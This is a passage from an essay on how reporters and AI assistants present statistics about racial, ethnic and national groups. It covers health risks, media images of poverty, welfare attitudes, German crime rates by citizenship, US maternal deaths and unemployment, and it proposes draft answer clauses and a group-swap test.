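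So the same number can lead a Black reader to take more care and a white reader to take less. To see how far each response is justified, suppose a city has 600,000 white and 130,000 Black residents, and a disease kills 4 in 10,000 white residents and 10 in 10,000 Black residents. The ratio is 2.5, as in Harell and Lieberman's survey, and the combined average is about 5 in 10,000. A Black resident who had assumed the average risk now has good reason to be more careful.

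A white resident who had assumed the average risk could reasonably lower the estimate only from 5 to 4, and 240 of the 370 people who died were white. Reporting only the ratio omits both facts and can lead white readers to think that the disease doesn't concern them, even though their own risk is nearly what they thought and they can infect other people.

For a general audience, a reporter or an assistant should give each group's rate and say that the disease also threatens people in the group with the lower rate. The review Madhusoodanan describes recommends naming the causes of a gap, reporting how it has narrowed, and mentioning what a group already does well. For example, Black adults are among the most likely to have regular preventive screening. These recommendations seem sensible, though the evidence for reporting progress is stronger than the evidence for explaining causes.

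### When the assistant is talking to a patient

An assistant often answers one person about their own body, whereas a newspaper has to write for Black and white readers at once. A man might say that he has sex with men and has a new partner, and ask which vaccines he needs before a holiday. *Monkeypox Virus Surveillance*, an August 2026 CDC report by Hutson, Minhaj and Hughes, found that mpox still disproportionately affects men who have sex with men in the United States. Unvaccinated people made up 76.1% of the cases, and their odds of going to hospital were 9.7 times those of people who had received both doses.

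An editor might reasonably keep gay men out of a headline about mpox. But if an AI assistant avoided the subject for the same reason, a gay man with good reason to get the mpox vaccine might never hear about it. The assistant should bring up mpox with him even if he doesn't ask.

The assistant should raise a group risk unasked when the user has said that they belong to the group and the information could change what they do next, for example by prompting them to have a test, get a vaccine or see a doctor sooner. If the same man asks about a sprained ankle, the answer shouldn't mention mpox. Information about the individual user should also take priority over the group's average. Someone who has had a genetic test for sickle cell disease doesn't need to hear how common the gene is among people with similar ancestry.

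The assistant shouldn't guess a person's group from a name, a photograph or an earlier, unrelated conversation. It can usually ask about the risk itself, for example whether anyone in the family has had the disease. The case is different when a doctor describes a patient and asks for possible diagnoses, because how common a disease is in the patient's group can be part of the answer, as it was for Fischl's Haitian patients, whose doctors needed to consider AIDS.

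Often the group makes no difference to the advice. If a 50-year-old Black woman asks whether she should be screened for colon cancer, the answer is yes, since doctors recommend regular screening for most people aged 45 to 75. Black Americans are 40% more likely to die of the disease, but telling her so wouldn't change the answer, and Nicholson and colleagues' results suggest that it could discourage her from being screened. If her stool test is positive, the assistant should urge her to get a date for the follow-up and to call the clinic if she hears nothing. Delays at this stage are a known problem for Black patients, but the advice is good for anyone, so the assistant can give it without mentioning race. If she asks whether her race matters, it should give her the 40% figure and the known causes of the difference.

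How an assistant introduces a group risk may also matter. Derricks and a colleague gave 401 adults a health message about HIV or flu that didn't mention race. Some were told they had received it because of their demographic details, and others that a computer had picked it at random. Black participants who were given the demographic explanation felt more judged on their race, and the more judged they felt, the less attentive they were and the less they trusted the sender. White participants didn't react this way. A second experiment, with 381 Black adults and a message about high HIV rates among Black Americans, had similar results. Many medical practitioners, however, think targeted information shows patients that somebody cares about them, according to SPSP, a society of psychologists.

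These participants had filled in a form and then received a message they hadn't requested, so a user who mentions a trait while asking for medical advice may well be less suspicious. But the assistant should still start with the recommendation and give the group as a reason for it, rather than open with "as a Black woman" or "because you're gay". Good general advice may not need tailoring. Physician's Weekly reported that in a trial with about 20,000 Black and white adults, doctors' video messages about Covid-19 worked equally well for both groups, and tailoring them to Black viewers didn't change behaviour.

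An assistant needs to be most careful when a group's average risk is low. White Americans get melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, more often than Black Americans do. If a Black user describes a mole that has changed shape, the assistant shouldn't offer that fact as reassurance. A doctor needs to look at the mole whatever the average risk, and a user who first hears that melanoma is rare in Black people may put off the visit.

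## Reporting poverty, work and welfare by group

The photographs an editor chooses for a magazine story about welfare can leave readers with a firm idea of which race it concerns, even if the text never mentions race. *Comparison of media portrayals of poverty in low-income versus affluent metropolitan areas* found that many newspaper reporters gave no race or ethnicity for the poor people in their articles. Rules about wording don't cover photographs of poor people, mug shots in crime reports, or a reporter's choice of which family to visit for an example.

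### Who appears in pictures of the poor

In *Race and Poverty in America*, Gilens (1996) collected every story on poverty that the American newsmagazines *Time*, *Newsweek* and *U.S. News and World Report* published from 1988 to 1992. The 182 stories came with 214 pictures showing 635 poor people. A coder judged whether each person was Black and could tell for 560 of them. A second coder checked a quarter of the pictures and agreed closely.

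Of those 560 people, 62% were Black, while Black people made up 29% of poor Americans. In a sample of 50 television news stories, the share was 65%. The magazines showed Black people less often in general. An earlier count that Gilens cites found them in 7.5% of the pictures in *Time* and *Newsweek* during the 1980s.

Gilens also argues that the most sympathetic stories pictured fewer Black people. All 36 people pictured in stories about the "underclass", a loose term for people in lasting poverty, were Black. The share of Black people was 40% in stories about employment programmes and 17% in stories about Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the 17% is one person out of six, and stories on poor children had a slightly higher share (60%) than stories on welfare (57%).

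The figures on work are more convincing. Among poor Black adults of working age, 42% actually had a job, but only 12% of those shown in the magazines did. For other poor adults, the figures were 54% and 27%. The magazines made both groups look less likely to work than they were, especially Black adults. They also showed only 13 elderly poor people in five years, two of them Black.

Part of the reason may be where photographers go. In the poorest neighbourhoods of the ten largest metropolitan areas, 61% of poor people were Black, so a photographer who worked only there would find roughly the same racial mix as in the magazines. But fewer than one in ten poor Americans lived in those neighbourhoods. Location also doesn't explain why so few of the Black people pictured had jobs. A single story could produce 400 to 4,000 photographs for editors to choose from. When Gilens asked six photo editors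 what share of the poor was Black, they guessed 42% on average. The public's median guess was 50%.

Readers take a run of pictures as a sample of the poor, so the pictures should reflect each group's share of poor people, not its poverty rate. An editor who defended such pictures by citing poverty rates would be using the wrong measure. The Root's *Hey, Media*, an opinion piece about food-stamp pictures in *The New York Times*, gives poverty rates of 27% for Black Americans, 25% for Latinos and 9% for white Americans. A picture desk that chose people in proportion to those rates would show 44% Black, 41% Latino and 15% white people.

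Later researchers repeated the count. *Poverty as We Know It* (Clawson and Trice, 2000) examined 149 photographs from five magazines. *Pre- and Post-Welfare Reform Media Portrayals of Poverty in the United States* (van Doorn, 2015) returned to Gilens's three magazines and found that Hispanic people appeared too rarely. Color of Change, a civil rights advocacy group, published a count of news and opinion pieces about families, and Quartz reported its main figures. The figures below for the two academic studies come from *Welfare Queens or Undeserving Poor?* (Easton, 2016), an undergraduate paper.

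| Count | Period | Black share of the poor shown | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilens | 1988–1992 | 62% | 29% |
| Clawson and Trice | 1993–1998 | 49% | 27% |
| van Doorn | 1992–2010 | 52% | 25% |
| Color of Change (families) | 2015–2016 | 59% | 27% |

The counts used different methods, but in each one the media showed about twice the true share. The tone may have improved somewhat. Easton found more sympathetic treatment of poor Black people in *Time* between 2001 and 2007. Clawson, updating the figures in 2017, said the divides had softened, though stories about the working poor "always" showed white people.

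She was speaking to the journalist Tracie McMillan for the New York Times' *Who Do We Think Of as Poor?* (2017). McMillan had once been broke and almost didn't apply for food stamps, because she half believed they weren't meant for white people. When she did apply, she got $16 a month. So the distorted picture can also harm people outside the group it stigmatises.

### What the pictures do to opinions

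In a 1985 survey that Gilens cites, 46% of white Americans who thought most poor people were Black wanted to cut welfare spending, compared with 26% of those who thought fewer than a quarter were. The survey can't establish that the belief caused the opposition. Experiments provide better evidence of causation, though some of the famous ones are weaker than their reputation suggests.

Franklin Gilliam describes an experiment on welfare coverage in *The 'Welfare Queen' Experiment*, published in Nieman Reports. The title refers to Ronald Reagan's story of a Chicago woman who lived well by fraud. Shoppers at a Los Angeles mall watched an 11-minute newscast, which for all but a control group included a story about a mother called Rhonda who worried about new welfare laws. Some viewers saw a photograph of a Black Rhonda, some saw a white Rhonda, and some saw no photograph. The photograph appeared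 twice, for about five seconds each time.

Among white viewers, the Black Rhonda raised opposition to welfare spending by 5% and the tendency to blame recipients by 10%, compared with the white Rhonda. But the white Rhonda produced the most hostility towards Black people, 12% more than the Black Rhonda and 23% more than no picture. Gilliam hadn't expected this and can only speculate about the cause. He mentions 136 participants in one part of the study, and with groups that small, differences of 5 or 10% could easily be chance. The experiment is therefore only a reason to doubt that replacing Black faces with white ones solves the problem.

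Brown-Iannuzzi, Payne and colleagues studied how people picture a welfare recipient. They blended the faces of a Black man, a white man, a Black woman and a white woman, and distorted the result to make 800 variants. Participants looked at 400 pairs and picked the face in each that looked more like a welfare recipient. The researchers averaged the chosen faces into one image and the rejected faces into another. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Image of ‘Typical’ Welfare Recipient Linked With Racial Stereotypes*, people who didn't know how the images were made rated the "recipient" as more African American, lazier and less competent than the other face. Another 229 people were less willing to give the "recipient" food stamps or cash.

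Averaging can make a modest shared tendency look like a picture everyone has in mind. The "recipient" also looked less happy and less attractive than the other face, so race may not be the only reason people wanted to give that person less.

Myers, Zhirkov and Lunz Trujillo reported in 2022 that white Americans opposed welfare mainly if they pictured recipients as unwilling to work, and that picturing them as Black made little consistent difference. This result seems to depend on the researchers' questions. Some already touched on whether recipients deserved welfare, and when other researchers asked about spending instead, picturing recipients as Black did predict opposition.

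In the largest test, *Race and Redistribution in the United States*, Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2022) asked 9,775 Americans about the racial make-up of welfare recipients and let them donate real money to groups campaigning for or against welfare spending. White participants guessed that 38% of recipients were Black; the true figure was about 21%. The economists then tried to shift people's beliefs by giving them different true figures, taken from recipients born in particular months and years.

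In the first experiment, each extra percentage point of welfare recipients that white participants believed to be Black raised the share donating *against* welfare by 0.7 points. In the second, it lowered the share donating *for* welfare by 0.1 points. Both effects are in the same direction, but their size is very uncertain. Just asking people about race before the donation, rather than after, lowered the share donating for welfare by 4.9 points.

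This may explain why accurate information made no significant difference. On the smaller estimate, correcting a white participant's guess from 38% to 21% would raise support by 17 × 0.1 = 1.7 points. Mentioning race seems to lower support by more than that.

Alesina, Miano and Stantcheva (2023), in *Immigration and Redistribution*, surveyed 22,506 people in the United States and five European countries. Americans thought on average that legal immigrants made up 36% of the population, when the figure was 10%. Respondents who were asked about immigration first supported less redistribution and gave less to charity. Videos showing the true number or origins of immigrants didn't offset this effect, and a video about one hard-working immigrant offset it only partly.

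A newsroom shouldn't replace figures with touching stories. One hard-working immigrant is no more representative than one idle immigrant, and an outlet that picks examples to raise or lower support for welfare is campaigning. The reason to use better pictures is accuracy, and it would apply equally if accurate pictures made welfare less popular.

### Arguing for a policy by race or by class

Politicians can present the same minimum wage as help for low-paid workers or as a way to close a racial gap. Micah English and Joshua Kalla tested class and racial arguments for six policies, including a $15 minimum wage, student debt relief and Medicare for All. The class argument raised support by 2.1 percentage points. They detected no effect from the racial argument or from one that combined the two. *If you want to talk about racism, talk about racism*, a commentary in the newsletter Slow Boring,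 calls the racial arguments "mildly counterproductive", a stronger claim than their result supports. It also reports that Black respondents found the class argument more persuasive than the racial one.

The commentary limits its advice to policies that aren't explicitly about race. A law against hiring discrimination needs an argument about discrimination. An assistant can apply the same distinction, but on grounds of relevance. If a user asks what a higher minimum wage would do, the answer should cover pay, jobs and prices, with effects by race if the user asks for them or if they change the conclusion. If the user wants a persuasive speech, the assistant can mention what English and Kalla found and let the user decide.

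### Newsroom rules and the monthly jobs figures

In 2020 the AP told reporters to write "homeless people" instead of "the homeless", to mention homelessness only when relevant, and not to portray homeless people as addicts or criminals. Britain's Clause 12 doesn't list poverty or unemployment, so someone claiming benefits can't use it to complain about a sneering description. The German press code requires a paper to make clear that a photograph is only symbolic if a hasty reader could mistake it for a picture of the real event. An editor can follow that rule and still illustrate every welfare story with a photograph of a Black family.

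American coverage of unemployment is more even-handed. Every month the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes rates for white, Black, Asian and Hispanic workers alongside the national rate. Because the groups are the same each time and include the majority, nobody has to decide each month whether race is relevant. Editors can still name groups selectively if they write only about the one whose rate has just jumped.

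A half-point change in a minority's unemployment rate often means little. If 7% of a minority's labour force is unemployed, two independent surveys that each reach 7,000 people in that labour force would differ by at least half a percentage point about a quarter of the time, even if nothing had changed. A report should therefore give the trend over several months. It should also say who counts as unemployed, because the official rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work and can fall when unemployed people give up.

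### Explaining an economic gap

Newsroom codes give little guidance on explaining why a gap between groups exists, though readers often argue about the causes. In the debate over the pay gap between Black and white Americans, for example, each side has evidence.

Discrimination is the easiest cause to test directly. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs. CVs with names such as Emily and Greg got 50% more callbacks than comparable CVs with names such as Lakisha and Jamal. This is strong evidence about the first stage of hiring, but it doesn't show how much of the pay gap is due to discrimination.

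People who emphasise schooling and skills can cite Neal and Johnson (1996). In their data, scores on a test taken before people started their careers accounted for all of the pay gap among young women and much of it among young men. Critics answer that unequal schools and segregated neighbourhoods helped cause the difference in scores. If so, adjusting for scores hides part of what the critics want to measure.

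Family structure matters for household poverty, since a home with one adult has at most one full wage. It explains less about what the children later earn. Chetty, Hendren and colleagues (2020) compared Black and white Americans whose parents had the same income, and found that parents' marital status explained very little of the gap in the children's adult incomes. The gap appeared only among men. Because the comparison holds parents' income fixed, it leaves out the effect of marital status on that income.

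For other groups, age and migration history may matter more. A group with many people in their twenties will earn less on average because pay tends to rise with experience. New immigrants may not yet speak the language well, or may hold qualifications that employers don't recognise. Their low pay is a poor guide to how their children will do. Abramitzky, Boustan and colleagues (2021) found that immigrants' children from nearly every country of origin moved up further than the children of US-born parents who were equally poor.

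The causes of a gap between groups overlap, so each can't be given its own separate percentage. Suppose the gap is $10,000, and that it shrinks by $6,000 after adjusting for schooling alone and by $5,000 after adjusting for neighbourhood alone. Those reductions add up to $11,000, more than the whole gap, because some people went to worse schools as a result of where they lived, and both adjustments count them.

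The name given to a gap between groups can suggest a cause. Quinn (2024), in *Experimental Effects of "Opportunity Gap" and "Achievement Gap" Frames*, found that people who read about an "opportunity gap" in education blamed culture or individuals slightly less, by a tenth of a standard deviation. Their stereotypes and policy views didn't detectably change. An assistant can avoid both terms by writing "the difference in test scores".

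When a user asks why a gap between groups exists, the assistant should give the main explanations, the best evidence for each and what that evidence leaves open. The explanations don't need equal space, and one without evidence shouldn't be included just because many people believe it. The most common explanation may also depend on which group is being discussed. Reynolds studied newspaper opinion pieces from 1994 to 2010 and found that contributors often blamed outside causes for poverty, but blamed poor people themselves when identifying them as African American. An assistant that learned from such writing should apply the same standard of evidence when explaining poverty in a white town as in a Black neighbourhood.

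### The people an assistant invents

A user may ask for a story about a woman who loses her job, a sample budget for a family on food stamps, or a case study for trainee social workers. The assistant then has to invent people, and a name alone can suggest a person's group, as it did to the employers in Boston and Chicago. A rule that covers only factual statements about groups would not apply to these invented people.

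A Black single mother on welfare is an ordinary character, and avoiding her would also misrepresent poverty. But if thousands of users ask for a poor character and most of them get her, the stories together do harm, even if no single story is at fault.

Even when each group's share of the characters matches its true share of poor people, a company also needs to look at what the characters do. Suppose a model writes 1,000 stories, each about a poor adult of working age, and 290 of the characters are Black, in line with Gilens's 29%. If the model gave them jobs at the same rate as the magazines did, 35 would be working, compared with about 122 at the true rate for those years.

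A clause for this might read:

> When you invent people, choose names and backgrounds that fit the setting and the user's request. Don't use a person's group to decide whether they are poor, employed, honest or in need of help. If nothing in a short example depends on who the person is, leave the group out.

Under this clause, a budget can refer to "two parents and a child". A story usually needs names, and they should fit its setting, or the assistant will repeat Gemini's mistake with historical figures. If the user specifies a group, the assistant should use that group.

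A model can't check whether it has given unemployed characters similar names across hundreds of conversations, but it can still make sensible choices within one. If someone in McMillan's position asks whether food stamps are for people like her, the assistant should give the income limit for her household. If it adds an example, it could use a family that earns a wage, since by McMillan's account just over half of the families on food stamps did.

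## Four requests taken through the steps

When a request involves a social group, an assistant has to decide whether the user asked about the group, which word to use for it, which figure and comparison to give, which causes have good evidence, and what to leave out. Three of the requests here are common questions about crime in Germany, maternal deaths in the United States and Black unemployment, for which government agencies published new figures in 2026. The fourth, to summarise an arrest report, needs no figures.

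### "Do immigrants commit more crime in Germany?"

The user has named the group, so the assistant has no reason to avoid naming it. But "immigrants" doesn't match the data, because German police record suspects' citizenship. They count a woman born in Cologne who has only a Turkish passport as a foreigner, and a Syrian man who became a German citizen last year as a German. The answer should refer to people without German citizenship.

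The figure most Germans have heard, 42.9%, was the share of non-Germans among violent-crime suspects in 2025, according to *PKS 2025*, an interior ministry press release. junge Welt reported the minister as saying that it was their share of *all* reported offences, a much larger category. DW's *German crime figures* (2026) found that non-Germans' share of suspects was more than twice their share of the population. This comparison is more useful, but the suspects include tourists and other non-residents, who aren't counted in the population.

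The government released rates for residents on 8 May 2026, in answer to a question from the AfD. The parliamentary paper *Tatverdächtigenbelastungszahl in Bezug auf ausgewählte Bevölkerungsgruppen im Erfassungsjahr 2025* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026) gives them for Germans and the ten foreign nationalities with the most violent-crime suspects. The figures below are suspects per 100,000 residents aged eight or over, with the ratio to the German rate in brackets.

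| Citizenship | Everyone | Men aged 18 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| German | 158 | 942 |
| Polish | 391 (2.5) | 1,437 (1.5) |
| Ukrainian | 479 (3.0) | 1,429 (1.5) |
| Turkish | 514 (3.3) | 2,446 (2.6) |
| Afghan | 1,508 (9.5) | 3,845 (4.1) |
| Syrian | 1,722 (10.9) | 5,106 (5.4) |

Comparing young men with young men roughly halves the Syrian and Afghan ratios. One reason is that a larger share of Syrian residents is male. The paper's rates give the share: the Syrian rate is 2,583 for men, 335 for women and 1,722 overall. If a share *m* of Syrian residents is male, then 2,583*m* + 335(1 − *m*) = 1,722, so *m* is 62%. The same calculation for Germans gives 48%. Age matters too, but the paper's oldest group, 21 and over, is little help because it combines 22-year-olds with pensioners. Age and sex don't explain everything, since Syrian boys and young men under 21 have five to seven times the German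 rate in each of the paper's age groups.

If the assistant gives a figure for all crime, it should leave out immigration offences, which Germans can hardly commit. Without them the Afghan rate falls from 9,284 to 8,028, still more than four times the German rate of 1,813.

All these people are suspects, and a case stays in the police statistics even if prosecutors later drop it, according to CORRECTIV's *Spotlight Spickzettel Polizeiliche Kriminalstatistik* (2026), a guide from an investigative newsroom. The population figures come from local registers, which become less accurate as people move without telling the authorities. Trends in sexual offences are even harder to establish because the list of offences changed in 2017 and 2018. Deutscher Bundestag (2026), a second parliamentary paper, published in August, advises comparing recent years with earlier ones cautiously, if at all.

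The main evidence on causes is a 2025 study by the ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich. DW reported that its researchers found no correlation between a district's share of immigrants and its crime rate from 2018 to 2023. They argue that foreigners tend to settle in cities, where there is more crime anyway. *Do Immigrants Affect Crime?* (2019) also found no positive association in 391 districts from 2003 to 2016. According to Alfapress, an Albanian news site, the ifo researchers also cite work that found crime rose with immigration to West Germany between 1996 and 2006.

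DW's report on the study opens by concluding that immigrants don't have a higher tendency to commit crime, which is more than district figures can establish. If foreigners offended at three times the German rate and grew from 15% to 16% of a district's population, the district's crime rate would rise by only about 1.5%, which is hard to detect. And if location alone explained the Syrian rate, Germans living in the same places would have to be violent-crime suspects at eleven times the national German rate. Location and poverty probably each explain some of the difference, but neither is likely to explain all of it.

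An assistant could withhold all this by answering, "Crime has many causes, and nationality doesn't determine anyone's behaviour." It could also mislead the user with a true sentence: "A 2025 study of German districts found no link between the share of immigrants and the crime rate." Most users would take that as a no. Quoting the 42.9% alone would mislead them in the other direction. A better answer is:

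> People without German citizenship are crime suspects more often than Germans are. In 2025 police recorded 158 violent-crime suspects per 100,000 residents with German citizenship. For the ten foreign nationalities with the most suspects, the rate ran from 391 (Poles) to 1,722 (Syrians), so about 98% of Syrians weren't suspects. Age and sex account for part of the difference. The Syrian rate was about 11 times the German rate overall, but about five times among men aged 18 to 20. City life and poverty probably explain some of the rest, but how much is unclear. The figures count suspects, not convictions (federal government, May 2026).

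The user gets an answer in the first sentence and can see how far the gap shrinks in a fairer comparison. The warning about sexual offences can wait until the user asks about them, and recent attacks in the news don't belong in the answer.

### "Why do Black women in the US die more often in childbirth?"

The user has again named the group, and "Black women" is the right term, but "in childbirth" should be changed because it is too narrow. The official count covers deaths from any cause related to the pregnancy, during it or within 42 days of its end. A user who thinks only of the delivery will overlook the weeks afterwards, when a new mother may be at home with a headache that needs urgent treatment.

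*Maternal Mortality Rates in the United States, 2024* (Hoyert, 2026) gives the CDC's latest figures. In 2024, there were 44.8 maternal deaths per 100,000 live births among Black women, compared with 14.2 among white, 12.1 among Hispanic and 18.1 among Asian women. That is about one death in 2,200 births for Black women and one in 7,000 for white women. That year 212 Black women died, and 67 would have died at the white rate.

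Adjusting for age barely changes the comparison, even though older mothers are at much higher risk. If white mothers had the same mix of ages as Black mothers, their rate would be 14.4 instead of 14.2.

The choice of year matters more. The Black rate was 69.9 in 2021, during the pandemic, and 37.3 in 2018, so an assistant could present 44.8 as progress or as failure. The fall from 50.3 in 2023 to 44.8 wasn't statistically significant. Neither was the rise among Asian women from 10.7 to 18.1, an increase from 23 deaths to 41. Hoyert also warns of possible errors on death certificates. The Policy Center for Maternal Mental Health, an advocacy group, prefers figures from the state and local committees that review each death.

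Hoyert doesn't discuss causes, so the assistant needs other research to explain the gap. Schooling doesn't explain it, since Petersen and colleagues (2019) found that Black graduates died of pregnancy-related causes at 5.2 times the rate of white graduates, counting deaths up to a year after the pregnancy. High blood pressure and some heart conditions are more common among Black women and make pregnancy more dangerous, but good care can prevent many of the deaths. Trost and colleagues (2022) reported that review committees judged more than 80% of pregnancy-related deaths across all groups to be preventable.

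The hospital also matters. In New York City, Howell and colleagues (2016) estimated that differences in where women gave birth could account for almost half of the gap in severe complications between Black and white women. This is good evidence, but it comes from one city and concerns complications, which are far more common than deaths. Direct evidence on discrimination by staff is more limited. In a 2023 CDC survey, 30% of Black mothers reported mistreatment during maternity care, compared with about 20% of all mothers. Such treatment could lead staff to miss warning signs, though the survey can't show how often it did.

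"Many factors affect maternal health, so anyone who is worried should talk to a doctor" withholds the answer. A worse reply would be: "Black women are more likely to have high blood pressure and less likely to see a doctor early in pregnancy." Both parts are true, but together they suggest that the explanation lies entirely with the women. The assistant could say instead:

> In the US in 2024, Black women died during pregnancy or in the six weeks after it at a rate of 44.8 per 100,000 births, compared with 14.2 for white women (CDC). Mothers' ages don't explain the gap, and it exists among graduates too. High blood pressure and some heart conditions are more common among Black women, but good care prevents many deaths from these conditions. Large differences between hospitals may account for almost half of the gap in severe complications in New York City. Mistreatment by staff may also contribute,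 though its effect on deaths is hard to measure.

This answer includes the women's health without treating it as the whole explanation, and it doesn't present one city's result on complications as a national finding on deaths. If the user says she is pregnant, the assistant should add that chest pain, trouble breathing or a severe headache needs urgent care, including in the weeks after the birth. That advice doesn't need to mention race.

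### "Why is unemployment higher among Black Americans?"

The premise of this question is true, though "why" questions can contain false ones. In November 2026 unemployment was 6.4% among Black Americans and 3.5% among white Americans, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), published on 4 December. A year earlier the rates were 8.2% and 3.9%. A table from EPI, an American think tank, *Unemployment rate by race and ethnicity, January 2020–September 2026*, shows a Black rate 1.7 to 5.5 percentage points above the white rate in every month with data.

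The Bureau's figures count white Hispanic people as "white", while Hoyert's maternal death rates put them in a separate group. An assistant that answers both questions in one conversation therefore needs to take some care with the word, because it refers to a different population in each answer.

According to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, the official unemployment rate counts only jobless people who have looked for work in the past four weeks or are waiting to be recalled from a layoff. The survey behind the rate also leaves out prisoners. Because Black men are more likely than white men to be in prison, the unemployment rates understate the gap between the two groups in the share of men who have jobs.

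This autumn's figures show how little one month's change can mean. The Black rate rose from 6.0% in August to 7.0% in September, and Marketplace's *The labor market might be OK, but there are signs of stress* (2026) led with that jump on 19 November. The October figure, already out by then, was down to 6.6%. In November the Bureau described a 0.7-point rise in the Asian rate as "little or no change" but said the white rate had "edged down" when it fell by 0.2 points. The survey includes far more white people, so it can detect smaller changes among them.

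Using four decades of American data, Cajner and colleagues (2017) found that measurable characteristics such as education and age explained very little of the gap in unemployment between Black and white workers. An important part of that gap was Black workers' higher risk of losing a job. They also found that lower schooling did explain most of the smaller gap for Hispanic workers.

That risk grows when the economy weakens. The Black rate rose by 3.5 points between April 2023 and November 2025, according to CEPR, another think tank, while the white rate rose by less than one. (CEPR gave 8.3% for November 2025, and the Bureau has since revised it to 8.2%.)

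Newer evidence of discrimination in hiring comes from Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), who sent about 83,000 invented applications to more than 100 large American companies. Employers contacted applicants with typically Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than those with typically white names, and a minority of the companies accounted for much of the difference. Such an experiment can't measure who later loses a job, and much of the gap arises from job loss.

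An assistant that declines to compare races leaves the user with nothing. The misleading answer would be: "Fewer Black adults have degrees, and unemployment is 2.4% among graduates but 3.8% among people who only finished high school." The figures are correct and the explanation sounds sensible. But the assistant would have picked a cause because it differs between the groups, without checking how much of the gap it accounts for. Compare:

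> In November 2026 unemployment was 6.4% among Black Americans and 3.5% among white Americans (Bureau of Labor Statistics). The Black rate has been higher in every month with data since 2020. Differences in schooling and age explain little of the gap. Black workers lose their jobs more often, especially when the economy weakens, and some large employers respond less often to applicants with typically Black names. The share of the gap that comes from discrimination is uncertain.

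The assistant should leave out explanations tested only on other outcomes. For example, a study of pay or household poverty may include nobody who is looking for work.

### "Summarise this arrest report"

Suppose that, according to the report, police arrested a 34-year-old Syrian national on Saturday night after he and a friend argued about money outside a bar. The friend has a broken nose, and the suspect is due in court on Monday. This time the user hasn't asked about the group, and the assistant chooses what to include.

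The man's nationality doesn't help explain a quarrel about money, so the summary should leave it out. It should also leave out his age, so that nationality isn't the only personal detail missing.

Some assistants might be so cautious that the news disappears: "Someone was hurt in an incident on Saturday, and the police are dealing with it." An assistant could also write, "Police arrested a Syrian after a man suffered a broken nose outside a bar." Every word is true, but the nationality has taken the place of the motive, and a quarrel between friends now sounds like an attack on a stranger. A better summary takes no more effort:

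> Police arrested a man on Saturday night after an argument about money outside a bar left his friend with a broken nose. He is due in court on Monday.

If the user then asks where the suspect is from, the assistant should reply that he is a Syrian national, according to the report. It shouldn't change that to "refugee" or "migrant", since nationality doesn't show how or why someone came. If the user is the man's lawyer, the first summary should include his nationality, because a foreigner under arrest has the right to have his consulate informed. An assistant that translates the report should keep everything in it.

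### Six draft clauses

No company or press council has adopted the clauses proposed below. Their form follows the German guidance on naming suspects.

| Subject | Default | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details nobody asked for | When you choose what goes into a text, leave out a person's group. | Include it if it helps explain the event, if the task needs it or if the user asks. Keep it in translations. | Write "a man" in a summary of a bar fight. If a judge detained him because he could flee abroad, say where he is from. |
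| Direct questions | Answer the question, with the best figure you can find, in the first two sentences. | If the premise is false, correct it first. If no decent figure exists, say so. | Asked whether immigrants commit more crime, start with the rates, not with a warning about generalising. |
| Words | Use the word that matches what the source counted. | Keep the wording of quotations. Use the user's own term in text written in the user's name. | For police figures based on passports, write "people without German citizenship". |
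| Figures | Give the rate for each group, with the source and the year. | Add a comparison within age or sex groups if it changes the picture. Say how many members of the group the figure doesn't describe. | Give the suspect rates for Syrians and Germans, then for young men in both groups. |
| Causes | Give a cause only if there is evidence that it accounts for part of the difference. | Say how much it explains, or that this is unknown. | Don't offer schooling as the reason for Black unemployment, because it explains little of the gap. |
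| Even treatment | Use the same form of answer whichever group the user names. | Depart from it where the law, the facts or medical advice differ between groups. | Asked about crime by Germans, give the same figures and explanations as for foreigners. |

The clause on unrequested details is the AP's relevance test with few changes. The clause needed exceptions for translating documents and preparing case files because newspapers don't do those tasks for their readers.

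The clause on direct questions had to reverse the German Press Council's rule that readers' curiosity does not justify mentioning a suspect's group. The advice on word choice comes from the AP's 2013 decision against labels, but it makes an exception for text the assistant writes in the user's name.

Newsrooms contributed much less to the clauses on figures and causes. The clause on figures comes from statistics, apart from the American broadcasters' warning about race as reported by police. The closest model for the clause on causes is the rule in medical journals, not newsrooms, against treating race as a biological cause by default. The clause on even treatment comes from the Dresden newspaper that named Germans as well as foreigners, but an assistant can apply it without naming everyone.

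### Swapping the group

A quick way to check the clause on figures is to ask about the majority instead: "Do Germans commit more crime in Germany?" If the assistant follows the same steps, it should write something like this:

> German citizens are suspects less often. In 2025 police recorded 158 violent-crime suspects per 100,000 German residents, so about 99.8% of Germans weren't suspects. For the ten foreign nationalities with the most suspects, the rate ranged from 391 (Poles) to 1,722 (Syrians). Age and sex account for part of the difference. Among men aged 18 to 20, the Syrian rate was about five times the German one, compared with about eleven times across all ages and both sexes. City life and poverty probably explain some of the rest, but how much is unclear. The figures count suspects, not convictions (federal government, May 2026).

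Most of the answer still works when the groups are swapped, but the remark that 99.8% of Germans weren't suspects sounds odd because nobody needs reassuring that most Germans aren't criminals. The same remark about Syrians seemed natural in the original answer, which suggests it was included to protect Syrians' reputation rather than to describe both groups.

The remark is useful because readers exaggerate how common rare traits are. But it is better to give both groups' figures in a form that includes the people who weren't suspects, such as "about 2 in 1,000 Germans and 17 in 1,000 Syrians were suspects". That sentence works whichever group the user asked about. The last condition in the clause on figures should therefore read: "Say how many members of *each* group the figure doesn't describe, or give both rates as counts out of 1,000."

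A model might also leave out the explanations when the groups are swapped, because a low crime rate doesn't seem to need explaining. It might mention age, poverty and city life when the user asks about Syrians but not when the user asks about Germans. The user would then think that Germans are simply more law-abiding, even though both answers contained the same rates.

The summary of the bar fight passes the test more easily, because the assistant would write the same two sentences if the suspect were German. But swapping the nationality wouldn't work for the suspect whom a judge detained because he could flee to Syria. A German suspect with no ties abroad might have gone home that evening, so the two summaries should differ.

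## Testing the rules, hearing complaints and revising

Asking a model the same question about Germans and Syrians can expose a fault in a draft clause within minutes. Newspapers have no such test, so their editors mostly learn from complaints that a rule has failed.

### What complaints reveal

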